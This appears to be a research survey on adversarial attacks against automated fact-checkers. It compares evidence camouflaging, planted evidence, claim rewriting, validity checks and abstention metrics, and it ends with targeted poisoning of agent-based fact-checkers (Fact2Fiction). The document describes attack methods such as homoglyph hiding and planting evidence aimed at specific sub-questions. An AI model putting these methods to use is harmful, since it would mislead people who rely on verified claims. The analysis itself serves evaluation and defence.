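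The closest recent comparison is *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026). Shah tested two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 190 real claims in each of four languages. The evidence for each claim was a professional fact-checking article from which another model had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. Shah then either deleted some of the sentences most similar to the claim or changed details in them.

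Llama's accuracy was 80.0 per cent with intact English evidence. At the lower of two severity levels (40 per cent), deletion reduced it to 55.8 per cent and misleading edits reduced it to 22.1 per cent. At the higher level (70 per cent), misleading edits reduced it to 16.8 per cent. False details also generally did more harm than missing ones in the other languages. The gap was much smaller on KGAT, which lost 28.6 points on refuted claims under the strongest camouflaging attack and 32.8 under the strongest planting attack.

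The two sets of results are hard to compare further because Shah does not report how many verdicts changed to each label. Of the 190 English claims, 181 were refuted and none were supported, and the models could choose among AVeriTeC's four labels. After a misleading edit, Llama may have called the false claims supported, as we would expect if the edits worked like planted evidence. It may also have answered "conflicting evidence", which would fairly describe an article in which only some sentences had changed. A fall from 80 to 22 per cent is consistent with either. Attack recall would not help distinguish them, since the models received the evidence directly and had no retriever to mislead.

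*GPE* also tests language-model verifiers on false evidence, including real documents in which an attacker has changed names, dates or quantities, but it does not test hidden evidence. Its six labels include "uncertain", which covers both insufficient evidence and highly conflicting evidence. Either hiding or planting evidence could therefore cause a shift to that label, so →NEI would no longer distinguish the two attacks as it did on KGAT.

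## Is "not enough information" a wrong answer when the evidence is gone?

The answer depends on whether a verdict is judged by truth, meaning that it matches the facts, or by warrant, meaning that it follows from the available evidence. For the claim that the Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon, REF is right by both standards as long as the collection contains the sentence that places the tower in Paris. If an attacker removes the location from that sentence, the claim is still false but the text no longer refutes it, so NEI is wrong by the standard of truth but right by the standard of warrant.

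Evaluators keep each claim's original label after an attack, so they measure accuracy against the truth of the claim. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, treat "not enough information" (NEI) as a property of a claim and its evidence together. On that view, the right label for the Lyon claim changes when the evidence changes.

Some camouflaging attacks do not make NEI warranted. Abdelnabi and Fritz note that homoglyph edits hide a sentence only from models. A person could still read "Paris" and see that the claim is false, so NEI is wrong by both standards. The verifier makes this error because it never received a readable location, but the evidence on the user's screen still refutes the claim.

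"Available" evidence can also mean either the sentences the verifier received or everything in the collection. Suppose an attacker leaves the sentence about Paris intact but crowds it out of the top five. NEI is the right answer given the five sentences the verifier received, but not given the whole collection, so the system has failed even though the verifier answered correctly.

By the standard of warrant, evidence also doesn't refute a claim just by failing to mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which uses a language model to check claims against evidence, instructs the model to answer "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence does not mention something. Without this rule, a careless judge would label too many claims false. So if camouflaging removes the support for a true claim, NEI is correct by the standard of warrant, but REF is wrong by both standards.

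### Harm to the user or sound abstention

If a platform puts warnings only on refuted claims, an attacker can remove the warning from a false claim by shifting the verdict from REF to NEI, without getting the fact-checker to endorse the claim. Abdelnabi and Fritz list denial of service among the dangers of their attacks, and warn that the lack of a verdict may give users a false sense of security. Readers also may not treat an undecided answer as neutral. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites a study of news headlines in which an "unsure" answer from a language model affected readers.

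Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* that a model should give a verdict only when it has sufficient evidence, because otherwise it relies on spurious correlations. This supports counting NEI as sound abstention. An NEI verdict can also prompt someone to look further, whereas a SUP verdict on a false claim gives nobody a reason to check again.

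Penalising NEI also rewards guessing. Because most AVeriTeC claims are refuted, a developer could keep a system's accuracy high under camouflaging, and so make it look robust, by having it answer "refuted" whenever it finds no evidence. The system would then call every true claim false once the supporting evidence was gone.

The two cases are compatible because one is about the attack and the other is about the verifier. Hiding the evidence harms the user even if the verifier is right to answer NEI once the evidence is gone. It is therefore reasonable to count the shift to NEI as damage when studying attacks, but not as an error when studying verifiers.

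### Putting a cost on each kind of error

An evaluator who wants a single figure for damage has to decide how much worse an inversion is than a neutral verdict. If an NEI verdict on a decidable claim costs 1 and an inversion costs c, then:

Cost of an attack = moves to NEI + c × inversions

Suppose a system correctly refutes 100 false claims. A hiding attack changes 40 of these verdicts, 38 to NEI and 2 to SUP. A planting attack changes 16, 2 to NEI and 14 to SUP. The table shows the penalty for each attack at different values of c.

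| Cost of an inversion (c) | Hiding attack | Planting attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 16 |
| 2 | 42 | 30 |
| 3 | 44 | 44 |
| 5 | 48 | 72 |
| 10 | 58 | 142 |

Accuracy corresponds to the first row, where every wrong verdict counts the same and the hiding attack is two and a half times as bad as the planting attack. The attacks are equally bad when c is 3, and above that the planting attack is worse. This break-even point is the difference in moves to NEI divided by the difference in inversions, here 36 ÷ 12. An evaluator who holds strictly to the standard of warrant would give NEI zero weight as an error whenever the evidence is really gone. If the evidence were gone for every move to NEI here, only the inversions would count, 2 for the hiding attack and 14 for the planting attack.

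The right value of c depends on who uses the verdicts. If a human fact-checker takes over every undecided claim, an NEI verdict adds a roughly fixed amount of work, and an inversion that reaches the public may be far worse. If a platform lets undecided claims circulate without a label, NEI on a false claim may be nearly as bad as SUP. The value of c also determines how much credit a defence gets for turning inversions into NEI verdicts, which doesn't raise accuracy. Publishing the two counts lets readers apply their own value of c.

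### Deleting the gold evidence

Abdelnabi and Fritz describe camouflaging as a "smarter delete", so the natural control is to delete the decisive sentences without putting anything misleading in their place. If camouflaging and deleting the same sentences give similar results, loss of information can explain the damage. If camouflaging does much more damage, it must also have misled or confused the verifier.

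They ran such a test on the 150 supported claims for which they had written counterclaims by hand. They removed the gold evidence, then added sentences generated from the counterclaims. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Evidence | Accuracy | →NEI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.3 | – |
| Gold evidence removed | 42.0 | 86.4 |
| Gold evidence removed, counter-evidence added | 52.6 | 38.4 |

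With 150 claims, the sampling error on the 42.0 is 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 150), or about 8 points either way, so the true value is probably between 34 and 50 per cent. The fall from 91.3 is far larger than this error. The →NEI of 86.4 is within the range that Abdelnabi and Fritz measured for camouflaging attacks, which supports the view that those attacks work mainly by removing usable information.

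The deletion control does not exactly match the main tests. Two of the camouflaging attacks left accuracy on supported claims below 30 per cent, lower than deletion did even after allowing for sampling error. The control used different claims, and it also affected different numbers of sentences. Those two attacks altered up to five top-ranked sentences per claim, whereas deletion removed only the sentences that annotators had marked, and some unmarked sentences may also have supported the claim. A closer control would delete exactly the sentences that the attack alters.

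KGAT still answered SUP for 63 of the 150 claims (42 per cent), which is troubling because accuracy counts those answers as successes. If no other sentence supported these claims, a verifier that followed the evidence would have answered NEI every time and scored zero accuracy. Some of the SUP verdicts may have rested on good evidence that no annotator had marked. Others may have come from the claim's wording, from facts the language model had learned in training, or from sentences that merely shared the claim's topic. Accuracy cannot separate these explanations, and a system that ignored its evidence would look the most robust.

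In the last row of the table, evidence against the claims surprisingly raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Approximate counts help to explain why. Removing the gold evidence reduced KGAT's correct verdicts by a net 74. If those were the only changes, about 64 verdicts became NEI and 10 became REF. With the counter-evidence added, the net loss was 58, about 22 to NEI and 36 to REF. The generated sentences therefore replaced about 42 NEI verdicts, 26 with REF and 16 with SUP.

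The attacker wanted the move to REF, but the move to SUP probably came from faulty counter-evidence. Abdelnabi and Fritz found that their text generator handled negation badly, so a counterclaim such as "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" could produce a sentence that places the tower in Paris. Other counterclaims did not contradict the original claim at all. In both cases, the generated text could give KGAT new evidence for SUP.

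The rise in accuracy is also less certain than the fall in →NEI. It would be significant under McNemar's test only if no more than 58 of the 150 claims switched between right and wrong, and the published totals do not include that number. Based on the approximate counts, the 95 per cent intervals for →NEI are 77 to 92 per cent without the counter-evidence and 27 to 51 per cent with it, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall.

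Measured by accuracy, KGAT was safer when counter-evidence was added than when evidence was only deleted, but it called more than three times as many true claims false. If an NEI verdict carries a penalty of 1 and an inversion a penalty of c, the total is 64 + 10c for deletion alone and 22 + 36c for deletion with counter-evidence. The second total is higher when c is above about 1.6.

### Do verifiers notice that a fact is missing?

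Atanasova and colleagues tested this directly in 2022, with verifiers built on three small language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They took claims from FEVER and two other datasets, keeping only those that all three verifiers judged correctly with full evidence. A program then deleted either a whole sentence from the evidence or a phrase whose removal left the sentence grammatical. Liu and colleagues list these deletions among attacks on evidence, though they were meant as a diagnostic test.

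The researchers sampled 1,000 deletions after which all three verifiers still treated the evidence as sufficient, 1,000 after which all three switched to NEI, and 1,000 on which they disagreed. Human annotators, instructed not to use their own knowledge, then judged whether the remaining text was enough to support or refute the claim. The labels in the resulting dataset, SufficientFacts, therefore reflect whether the evidence warrants a verdict.

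When all three verifiers switched to NEI, the annotators agreed that the evidence was insufficient in 972 of 1,000 cases. When all three kept their verdict, the annotators found the evidence insufficient in 430 of 1,000. The verifiers therefore erred mostly by failing to abstain. The 43 per cent is not the share of all missing facts that verifiers overlook, because the researchers chose equal numbers of cases from the three groups. Atanasova and colleagues assume that the verifiers were relying on patterns in the claims or on knowledge from training.

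The verifiers detected a missing date in 63 per cent of cases, but a missing adverbial modifier in only 21 per cent. One claim in the set is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. If "heavily" is removed from the evidence, what remains shows only that he revised it. An attacker who hid that word would probably change few verdicts, and the attack would look like a failure even though the evidence no longer supported the whole claim.

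Training can reduce the problem. Atanasova and colleagues added examples with deleted evidence to BERT's training data for HoVer, a dataset whose claims require several pieces of evidence. This raised BERT's macro-F1 on SufficientFacts from 58.2 to 75.0 and slightly improved its score on the ordinary test.

### Abstention by language models

More recent work suggests that a verifier's response to missing evidence depends heavily on the NEI examples it was trained on. Qiu and colleagues trained the same small model, DeBERTa, several times on scientific claims, varying only the evidence paired with the NEI examples. They then tested it on 54 passages that were on the right topic but that human annotators said did not settle the claim.

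A version trained with a fixed "no evidence" marker recognised none of the 54. Training with unrelated passages raised this to 21.6 per cent, but the model called 57.4 per cent of the claims supported. Training with on-topic passages that did not settle the claim gave 69.1 per cent. Camouflaged evidence is usually on topic but incomplete, like these test passages. A verifier trained on unrelated text might therefore call a false claim supported after camouflaging, which would keep →NEI low and make the attack look like planting.

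Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model that can follow instructions without special training. It recognised 96.3 per cent of the insufficient passages, partly because it overused the NEI label. In the full test it answered NEI for 45.3 per cent of claims, when the correct share was 34.5 per cent. After training on the "no evidence" marker, it recognised only 1.1 per cent of the insufficient passages. When trained on a balanced mixture instead, it recognised 85.6 per cent and answered NEI for 34.3 per cent of claims in the full test, so this model had learned to tell sufficient evidence from insufficient evidence.

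*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reports a test closer to the deletion experiment, in which the annotated evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims was replaced with passages written for other claims. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters still gave a decided verdict on 43 claims, 27 of which matched the correct label. One with 27 billion parameters did so on 21 claims, and 17 matched. These matching verdicts were correct when judged by truth, even though the annotated evidence was missing. Some of the substitute passages may have been relevant by chance.

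The larger model abstained more than the smaller one even when it had the evidence, which weakens the case that it is better at abstaining. With the annotated evidence present, it answered NEI on 151 claims, against 93 for the smaller model, and recognised only 44 of the 105 supported claims, against 72. The paper concludes that its models differed in how readily they decided and did not separate sufficient from insufficient evidence. In one case the larger model did not confirm that two named men had been jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, because the passage described the crime and sentence without naming them. The annotators had accepted that passage as sufficient, so whether the evidence warrants a verdict also depends on how much inference the evaluator allows.

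Verifiers seem more likely to give unsupported verdicts when the passages are about the claim's subject. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to check 65 Wikipedia claims labelled NEI. When the system searched small collections, most of which had nothing on the claim's subject, it answered 49 correctly. When it searched all of Wikipedia, it answered 14 correctly and called 48 supported or refuted. A few of those 48 verdicts may have rested on evidence that the annotators missed. But the result suggests that a verifier that rarely gives unsupported verdicts on passages written for other claims may give them more often after camouflaging, which leaves it with text about the right subject.

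The same study also found unwarranted abstentions. In the small collections, 34 claims with a SUP or REF label ended as NEI, and for 33 of them the verifier had received the complete annotated evidence. The model itself abstained on 15 of the 33, and rules that checked its answer changed a SUP or REF verdict to NEI on the other 18. Across ten language models given identical passages, 8 to 38 per cent of the supported and refuted claims ended as NEI. An NEI verdict after an attack is therefore weak evidence that the attack removed anything, unless the evaluator also checks what the verifier received.

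Many systems let the model that gives the verdict also decide whether to abstain. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which the model decides, without a separate calculation, whether the evidence is good enough or the answer should be "uncertain". The system also tags its sources, with one tag for knowledge from the model's training. In a camouflaging test, that tag could help identify correct verdicts that came from memory, although the system assigns the tag to its own work.

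In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) make the decision more explicit by splitting a scientific claim into minimal conditions and checking each one against the evidence before supporting the claim, refuting it or abstaining. After testing six models, they concluded that judging when the evidence suffices was harder than choosing the best model.

Evaluators can score that judgement separately from accuracy. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) counts NEI as right when the search failed to return the matching article and wrong when it succeeded. This gives two measures:

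Abstention precision = NEI verdicts on claims with insufficient evidence ÷ all NEI verdicts

Abstention recall = NEI verdicts on claims with insufficient evidence ÷ all claims with insufficient evidence

In the deletion test, KGAT still answered SUP for 42 per cent of the 150 claims. If all 150 had lost their support, its abstention recall was at most 58 per cent.

The 2025 study's test for sufficient evidence would fail under camouflaging, because a search can still return the right article after an attacker has removed the decisive fact from it. Someone has to read the altered passages as they appear on the page and judge whether they still settle the claim. A sentence that spells "Paris" with lookalike letters should still count as sufficient evidence.

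## Are the counted successes valid attacks?

Rewording a claim can change which verdict is right, just as removing the evidence can. Suppose a fact-checker correctly refutes "The Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon", and an attacker rewords the claim as "The Eiffel Tower stands in a French city". If the verdict changes to SUP, an evaluator who still uses the old label will count a successful attack, even though the new claim is true and the fact-checker judged it correctly. A valid attack would have changed the verdict while keeping the false statement that the tower is in Lyon.

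Software that rewords claims often makes this mistake. Thorne and Vlachos cite a test of automatic paraphrasing in which 17.7 to 22.3 per cent of the outputs were not paraphrases and 14.0 to 19.3 per cent were ungrammatical. Their own hand-written rules have a known effect on the label. For example, one rule negates the false claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which changes the correct verdict from "refuted" to "supported".

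A rewording that changes the correct verdict can still be a fair test if the evaluator updates the label. In *DeSePtion*, for example, Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020) added "born in Seattle" to the claim that Duff McKagan is an American citizen, and changed the label to NEI because they had no evidence in Wikipedia for the addition. A fact-checker that answers NEI is correct, but someone who only compared its verdicts before and after the rewording might mistake the shift to NEI for an error.

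### Correctness in FEVER 2.0

In FEVER 2.0, annotators checked the claims that each team submitted. The correctness rate, c(a) in the earlier potency formula, is the share they accepted as sound. In the figures below, "potency" is the average error rate before weighting by c(a), and "adjusted potency" is the rate after weighting.

Hidey and colleagues published these figures for four sets of claims. Their own set is in the third row, and all values except the number of claims are percentages.

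| Attack | Claims | Potency | Correctness rate | Adjusted potency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' rules for rewording and negating | 498 | 60.3 | 82.3 | 49.7 |
| Mostly comparisons of areas and implied meanings | 102 | 79.7 | 64.7 | 51.5 |
| Several facts, dates, ambiguous names | 501 | 68.5 | 81.4 | 55.8 |
| Claims generated by GPT-2, filtered by hand | 79 | 80.0 | 84.8 | 66.8 |

Before the adjustment, the second and fourth attacks were almost equal. Afterwards they were 15 points apart, because more than a third of the claims in the second set were faulty. (The product for the fourth attack is 67.8, not the published 66.8, but the ranking is the same.)

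Multiplying potency by the correctness rate gives a meaningful figure only if potency excludes the faulty claims, as Thorne and Vlachos specified. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are sound, and a system gets 40 of the sound claims and all 20 faulty ones wrong. Potency on the sound claims is 50 per cent, and adjusted potency is 0.8 × 50, or 40 per cent, which is the share of submitted claims that were sound and fooled the system. If potency included the faulty claims, it would be 60 per cent, and adjusted potency would be 48 per cent, which still includes some false successes.

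### Checking each part of a claim

FEVER 2.0 limited the number of claims per team so that people could check them. A language model can produce thousands of rewordings, too many for most researchers to check by hand. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the check for one kind of attack, in which a language model rewrites a false claim and the evidence stays fixed. A rewrite is valid if it still makes the original false statement.

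One example is the claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The evidence dates it to 2007. GPT-4.1's rewrite attributed the claim to "insider reports" but kept the year 2010. Mistral-7B's changed the year to 2007 and added that some insiders put the filming in 2005. Both rewrites changed the verifier's verdict, but only GPT-4.1's kept the error the verifier was supposed to catch.

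The check has two steps. First, a language model splits the original claim into "atoms", each with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect its truth, such as dates, places, quantities and negations. The film claim might become the subject "Reign Over Me", the relation "is", the object "an American film" and the modifier "made in 2010". Cen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 2,000 annotated examples to do this. In their evaluation, it split 376 of 400 texts correctly, compared with 260 for GPT-4.1, which was given only instructions.

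The rewrite then goes through a check called the validity gate. A second model judges whether the rewrite still implies each original atom, and fixed rules check details such as dates, quantities and words that mean "only". The rewrite fails if it loses even one atom. It may add new information, since the gate tests only whether the rewrite preserves the original statement.

For N false claims that the verifier correctly refuted before the attack, the two success rates are:

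ASR = rewrites that receive any verdict other than REF ÷ N

Validity-aware ASR = rewrites that receive any verdict other than REF and pass the gate ÷ N

### What remains after the check

Cen and colleagues took 400 refuted claims from FEVER and had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B rewrite each one in five ways, producing 4,000 rewrites. Both models were given the evidence but had only one attempt per claim and no feedback from the verifiers. The two verifiers, built on Gemma-7B and the much smaller BERT, had correctly classified 375 and 331 of the original claims as refuted, respectively. The table gives ASR and then validity-aware ASR, as percentages.

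| Type of rewrite | Rewriter | Gemma-7B: ASR / valid | BERT: ASR / valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual or varied wording | GPT-4.1 | 17.07 / 2.40 | 12.69 / 10.27 |
| | Mistral-7B | 40.53 / 4.80 | 25.68 / 9.67 |
| Complex claims with several facts | GPT-4.1 | 8.00 / 7.47 | 57.10 / 51.66 |
| | Mistral-7B | 68.27 / 8.80 | 90.03 / 15.11 |
| Facts mixed from different contexts | GPT-4.1 | 16.53 / 8.27 | 31.12 / 13.29 |
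| | Mistral-7B | 37.07 / 4.27 | 58.61 / 14.20 |
| Omission of details | GPT-4.1 | 41.07 / 2.13 | 25.08 / 1.51 |
| | Mistral-7B | 78.40 / 0.27 | 49.85 / 0.00 |
| Addition of an unsupported detail | GPT-4.1 | 2.93 / 2.93 | 11.18 / 11.18 |
| | Mistral-7B | 41.87 / 6.67 | 38.97 / 12.69 |

The gap between the attack success rate (ASR) and the validity-aware ASR is largest for Mistral-7B's omissions against Gemma-7B. The omissions changed 294 of 375 verdicts, an ASR of 78.40 per cent, but only one of those 294 rewrites passed the gate, so the validity-aware ASR is 0.27 per cent.

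The test's design partly explains that gap, because this type of rewrite removes or weakens factual details and the gate rejects any rewrite that loses one. Cen and colleagues adapted this type of rewrite partly from attacks on evidence, where leaving out the decisive fact is a legitimate way to camouflage it. In a claim, the decisive fact is usually the falsehood, so a rewrite that succeeds by omitting it almost has to be invalid.

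The other four types are a fairer test, but most of their successes were also invalid. Only 171 of the 871 changed verdicts against Gemma-7B (20 per cent) came from valid attacks, and 457 of the 1,077 against BERT (42 per cent). Casual rewording should not change the facts, yet 134 of Mistral-7B's 152 successes of this type against Gemma-7B failed the gate.

The check also changes which rewriter looks more dangerous. Across all five types, Mistral-7B changed 998 of Gemma-7B's verdicts and GPT-4.1 changed 321, but their valid successes were almost equal, at 93 and 87. Against BERT, Mistral-7B had nearly twice as many successes as GPT-4.1 (871 to 454) but fewer valid ones (171 to 291).

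The ranking of the verifiers can also reverse. When GPT-4.1 used casual wording, Gemma-7B had a higher ASR than BERT (17.07 against 12.69 per cent) but a much lower validity-aware ASR (2.40 against 10.27 per cent). A developer who chose between them on raw ASR for this attack would have picked BERT, which let more of the original falsehoods through.

A small follow-up test suggests that the changes in meaning caused many of the changed verdicts. Cen and colleagues took 40 invalid successes and had GPT-4.1 restore the lost or altered facts with as few edits as possible. All 40 repaired rewrites passed the gate, but only nine still fooled the verifier they had fooled before the repair. The repairs also changed some wording, which may explain part of the drop.

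### An invalid attack can still expose an error

When a rewrite is invalid, the new verdict may be right or wrong. Cen and colleagues show several rewrites of the claim "Danger UXB is a desk". The evidence describes *Danger UXB* as a television series. GPT-4.1 changed the claim to "Danger UXB is a television series", so SUP became the right answer. Mistral-7B changed the original claim to a vague sentence about devices for dealing with explosives and left out the name. The evidence doesn't settle that version, so NEI would be right.

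GPT-4.1 also produced "Danger UXB is a piece of furniture". This claim fails the gate because "a piece of furniture" is less specific than "desk", but it is still false. The verifier refuted it. If the verifier had answered SUP, validity-aware ASR would have left out a real error.

ASR therefore overstates the verifier's errors, because it counts verdicts that became correct. Validity-aware ASR can understate them, because it excludes errors on new false claims, but it is the right measure of whether an attacker got a particular false claim past the verifier. To measure how often the verifier is wrong, an evaluator would have to relabel every rewritten claim.

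An automatic check gives some idea of what went wrong in the 1,139 invalid successes against Gemma-7B. In the published counts, it marked 92 per cent as having lost or weakened a detail and 62 per cent as having replaced the false statement with something the evidence supports, so the two groups overlap. In the second group, SUP may often have been the right verdict for at least part of the new claim.

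### Could the verifiers answer "not enough information"?

"Any verdict other than REF" could mean SUP or NEI, which cause different harms. Cen and colleagues describe FEVER as having three labels but define their task with only two, supported and refuted. Their training data contain 123,646 supported examples, 49,117 refuted examples and no NEI examples.

The total, 172,763, equals the size of the FEVER training set in BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on systems that judge the credibility of text. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, removed the NEI claims from that set, leaving two labels. The data outside the training set also match, with 19,415 examples in both BODEGA and *AtomEval*. The verifiers in *AtomEval* could therefore very probably answer only SUP or REF, although the paper does not state this.

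If so, every success in the table was an inversion, and →NEI is undefined. The verifiers also couldn't correctly label a rewrite that had become too vague to support or refute, because they could only output SUP or REF. Since 72 per cent of their training examples were supported, they may have predicted SUP too often for these rewrites, which could have inflated the ASR for omissions.

Adding an NEI label would not solve the problem by itself. If a verifier correctly answered NEI for a vague rewrite, ASR would still count the rewrite as a successful attack because the verdict was not REF. Evaluators who test verifiers with three labels should report verdicts that change to SUP separately from those that change to NEI, both before and after the validity check.

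### Similarity and fluency filters

A common and easier way to exclude bad rewrites is to keep only those that resemble the original claim or read fluently. Cen and colleagues tested both filters. The similarity filter kept rewrites that scored at least 0.65 on a model that compares the meaning of sentences. The fluency filter kept those with a perplexity of 100 or less, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text.

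Neither filter lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for omissions nearly as much as the validity gate did. GPT-4.1's omissions had an ASR of 41.07 per cent against Gemma-7B. The similarity filter lowered this to 40.27 per cent and the fluency filter to 20.53 per cent, while validity-aware ASR was 2.13 per cent. The similarity filter kept 151 of the 154 successes, and at most eight of those 151 were valid.

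The fluency filter also removed valid attacks. When GPT-4.1 added an unsupported detail to claims, all 37 of its successes against BERT passed the gate, but only 33 passed the fluency filter. A claim's fluency does not determine whether it preserves the original falsehood.

Raising the similarity threshold probably would not help, because it would tend to remove more of the valid attacks than of the invalid ones. GPT-4.1's successful omissions against BERT had an average similarity of 0.840, and the gate rejected 94 per cent of them. Its successful complex rewrites had a lower average similarity, 0.803, but the gate rejected under 10 per cent of them. Adding a harmless clause can change a sentence much more than omitting one decisive word.

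Przybyła and colleagues also object to thresholds, because there is no easy way to choose one that guarantees the label still holds. BODEGA gives each attack that changes the verdict a score instead:

BODEGA score = semantic score × character score

An attack that leaves the verdict unchanged scores zero. The semantic score comes from a model that compares meaning. The character score is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer text.

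Changing "2010" to "2007" in "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010." corrects the claim's only error with two edits in 47 characters. The character score, calculated over the claim alone, is 0.96. The semantic score should be lower, since Przybyła and colleagues chose a model whose training included contradictions. But unless the semantic score is zero, the attacker still gets some credit for making the claim true.

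### How accurate is the gate?

To test the gate, two expert annotators judged 400 rewrites, 40 for each combination of rewriter and type of rewrite. Against their judgements, the gate had a precision of 80.95 per cent and a recall of 94.44 per cent. It passed 52.5 per cent of the rewrites. These three figures imply the following counts.

| Annotators' judgement | Passed the gate | Failed the gate |
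|---|---|---|
| Valid | 170 | 10 |
| Invalid | 40 | 180 |

The gate accepted 40 of 220 invalid rewrites and rejected 10 of 180 valid ones. Validity-aware ASR is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

The gate's error rate probably varies by type of rewrite. If it passed 18 per cent of invalid rewrites of every type, about 50 of Mistral-7B's 294 successful omissions against Gemma-7B should have passed, but only one did. The gate is apparently much stricter with omissions and more lenient with other types, which makes the figures for those types less certain. Cen and colleagues did not publish its accuracy for each type, or for successful attacks alone.

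One of the paper's examples shows how an invalid rewrite might pass the gate. GPT-4.1 described Danger UXB as a type of desk that "shares its name with a well-known British television series". The gate accepted this because the rewrite keeps the statement about the desk. But the rewritten claim seems to be about something other than the series, so evidence about the series doesn't refute it. By the paper's standard, the evidence should refute a valid rewrite for the same reason it refutes the original, so this one arguably fails. The gate compares the rewrite only with the original claim, and a second check against the evidence could catch such cases.

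The gate still did better than simpler automatic checks. When Cen and colleagues judged validity directly from the claim, evidence and rewrite, without the atoms, precision fell to 60.43 per cent. They tested the gate mainly on short English claims from FEVER, and note that they have not tested it on longer claims, other languages or evidence from the open web.

### Validity when the attacker changes the evidence

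The gate does not work for attacks on evidence. These attacks leave the claim unchanged, so every atom is preserved and every attack would pass. Requiring the altered evidence to preserve the facts would not work either, because the attacker often aims to remove or falsify them. Abdelnabi and Fritz instead expect altered evidence to make sense, be grammatical and avoid attracting attention. On a closely moderated page, it may also need to keep much of the original content.

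Planted evidence should also not just repeat the claim. Grover copied the claim word for word for roughly 20 per cent of the claims attacked (not 20 per cent of the articles). Du and colleagues regard these copies as unrealistic because, without coordination, someone writing a false article would not know the exact wording of the claim that is later checked. Coordination is possible if the same person spreads both the claim and the evidence.

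The systems misjudged the claims with copies more often than the rest, but Du and colleagues maintain that this does not affect their conclusions. Their totals allow a rough check. KGAT's accuracy on refuted and NEI claims together fell by 41.7 percentage points. Even if KGAT had switched from a right to a wrong verdict on every claim with a copy, those claims would explain only about 20 points, so at least half of the fall came from other claims. MLA, the more robust system, lost 24.1 points, so by the same calculation at least about 4 points came from other claims. The check therefore supports their conclusion much more strongly for KGAT than for MLA.

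In one test, they appended the claim to Wikipedia articles as an exact copy, as a paraphrase, or with key words replaced. Comparing the three versions shows how much an exact copy can matter. The table gives KGAT's accuracy in per cent.

| Appended sentence | REF | NEI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 69.0 |
| Claim with key words replaced | 68.9 | 16.7 |
| Paraphrase of the claim | 51.7 | 22.7 |
| Exact copy of the claim | 23.8 | 0.02 |

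Averaged over both labels, the exact copy lowered KGAT's score by 58.9 points and the paraphrase lowered it by 33.5. A study that allows copies could therefore report a much stronger attack than one that excludes them.

The sentences with replaced words are a valid test of the verifier but a poor simulation of disinformation. For the claim that Damon Albarn's debut album came out in 2011, one such sentence was "Matt Coldplay's debut album was released in 202." Irrelevant text like this should not have changed the verdict, yet it did more damage on NEI claims than paraphrases did. Anyone who inspected the evidence, however, would see that something was wrong.

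High similarity to the claim can be a warning sign in planted evidence, whereas it counts as a mark of quality in the filters for rewritten claims. Abdelnabi and Fritz excluded exact copies when they filtered their generated sentences. A generator they trained on a tenth of the data wrote simpler sentences that supported the claim more directly. These lowered KGAT's accuracy to 25.1 per cent, while Grover's articles lowered it to 28.9 per cent. With more training data, the sentences became more varied and more like real Wikipedia text, but the attack was weaker.

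How closely planted evidence resembles the claim does not show whether people would notice it. Du and colleagues showed online workers the retrieved sentences for 1,000 claims and asked which ones a machine had written. The workers found only 23.6 per cent of the machine-written sentences, and about half of the sentences they picked were not machine-written. This suggests that the text could escape casual inspection, but it does not show that readers would believe it. Abdelnabi and Fritz left the effect of their attacks on readers to future work, and noted that measuring how well their changes resist detection on Wikipedia would be hard without making real edits.

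Planted sentences that look plausible individually may also contradict each other. The three about *Soul Food*, a 1997 film, gave release dates in 2004, 2009 and 2012. A reader who saw only one might accept it, but KGAT retrieved all three together. Evaluators should therefore judge planted passages as a group, as the verifier and its users would see them.

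## How do the measures behave on fact-checkers built from language-model agents?

The same measures apply to fact-checkers built from language-model agents, such as InFact and DEFAME, but a single retrieval figure describes them less well than it describes KGAT. KGAT searches once for each claim, and its verifier reads the five retrieved sentences together. The agent-based fact-checkers search repeatedly and reason about each batch of results.

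### Several searches for one claim

An agent checking the claim that the Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon might ask which city the tower is in, whether anyone has moved it, and who first published the claim. A planted passage that puts the tower in Lyon would probably be retrieved for the first question but not the third.

He and colleagues give a similar example from AVeriTeC, the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A planted passage in which his friends confirm the letter directly supports the claim but does not help answer the sub-question of who first published the story. The genuine evidence on that question leads to Scoopertino, a satirical website, and may be enough to reach the right verdict.

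Attack recall and the contamination share, when calculated for the whole claim, don't show how planted passages are distributed across sub-questions. Suppose a system asks four sub-questions and reads five passages for each, and five of the 20 passages are planted. If all five answer the same sub-question, the attacker controls that answer and the other three answers are clean. If they are spread roughly evenly, most of the passages for every sub-question are genuine. Attack recall is the same in both cases, and the contamination share is 25 per cent in both.

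One test by He and colleagues shows how much the distribution of planted passages across sub-questions can matter. Their attack, Fact2Fiction, aims more passages at the sub-questions that seem most important to the verdict. They compared it with a version that spread the same number of passages evenly. With about eight planted passages per claim, the contamination share on InFact was almost the same, at 25.4 per cent for the full attack and 24.8 per cent for the even version. But the full attack inverted 46.0 per cent of the verdicts, compared with 33.6 per cent for the even version. On DEFAME, the full attack inverted 42.4 per cent and the even version 34.6 per cent.

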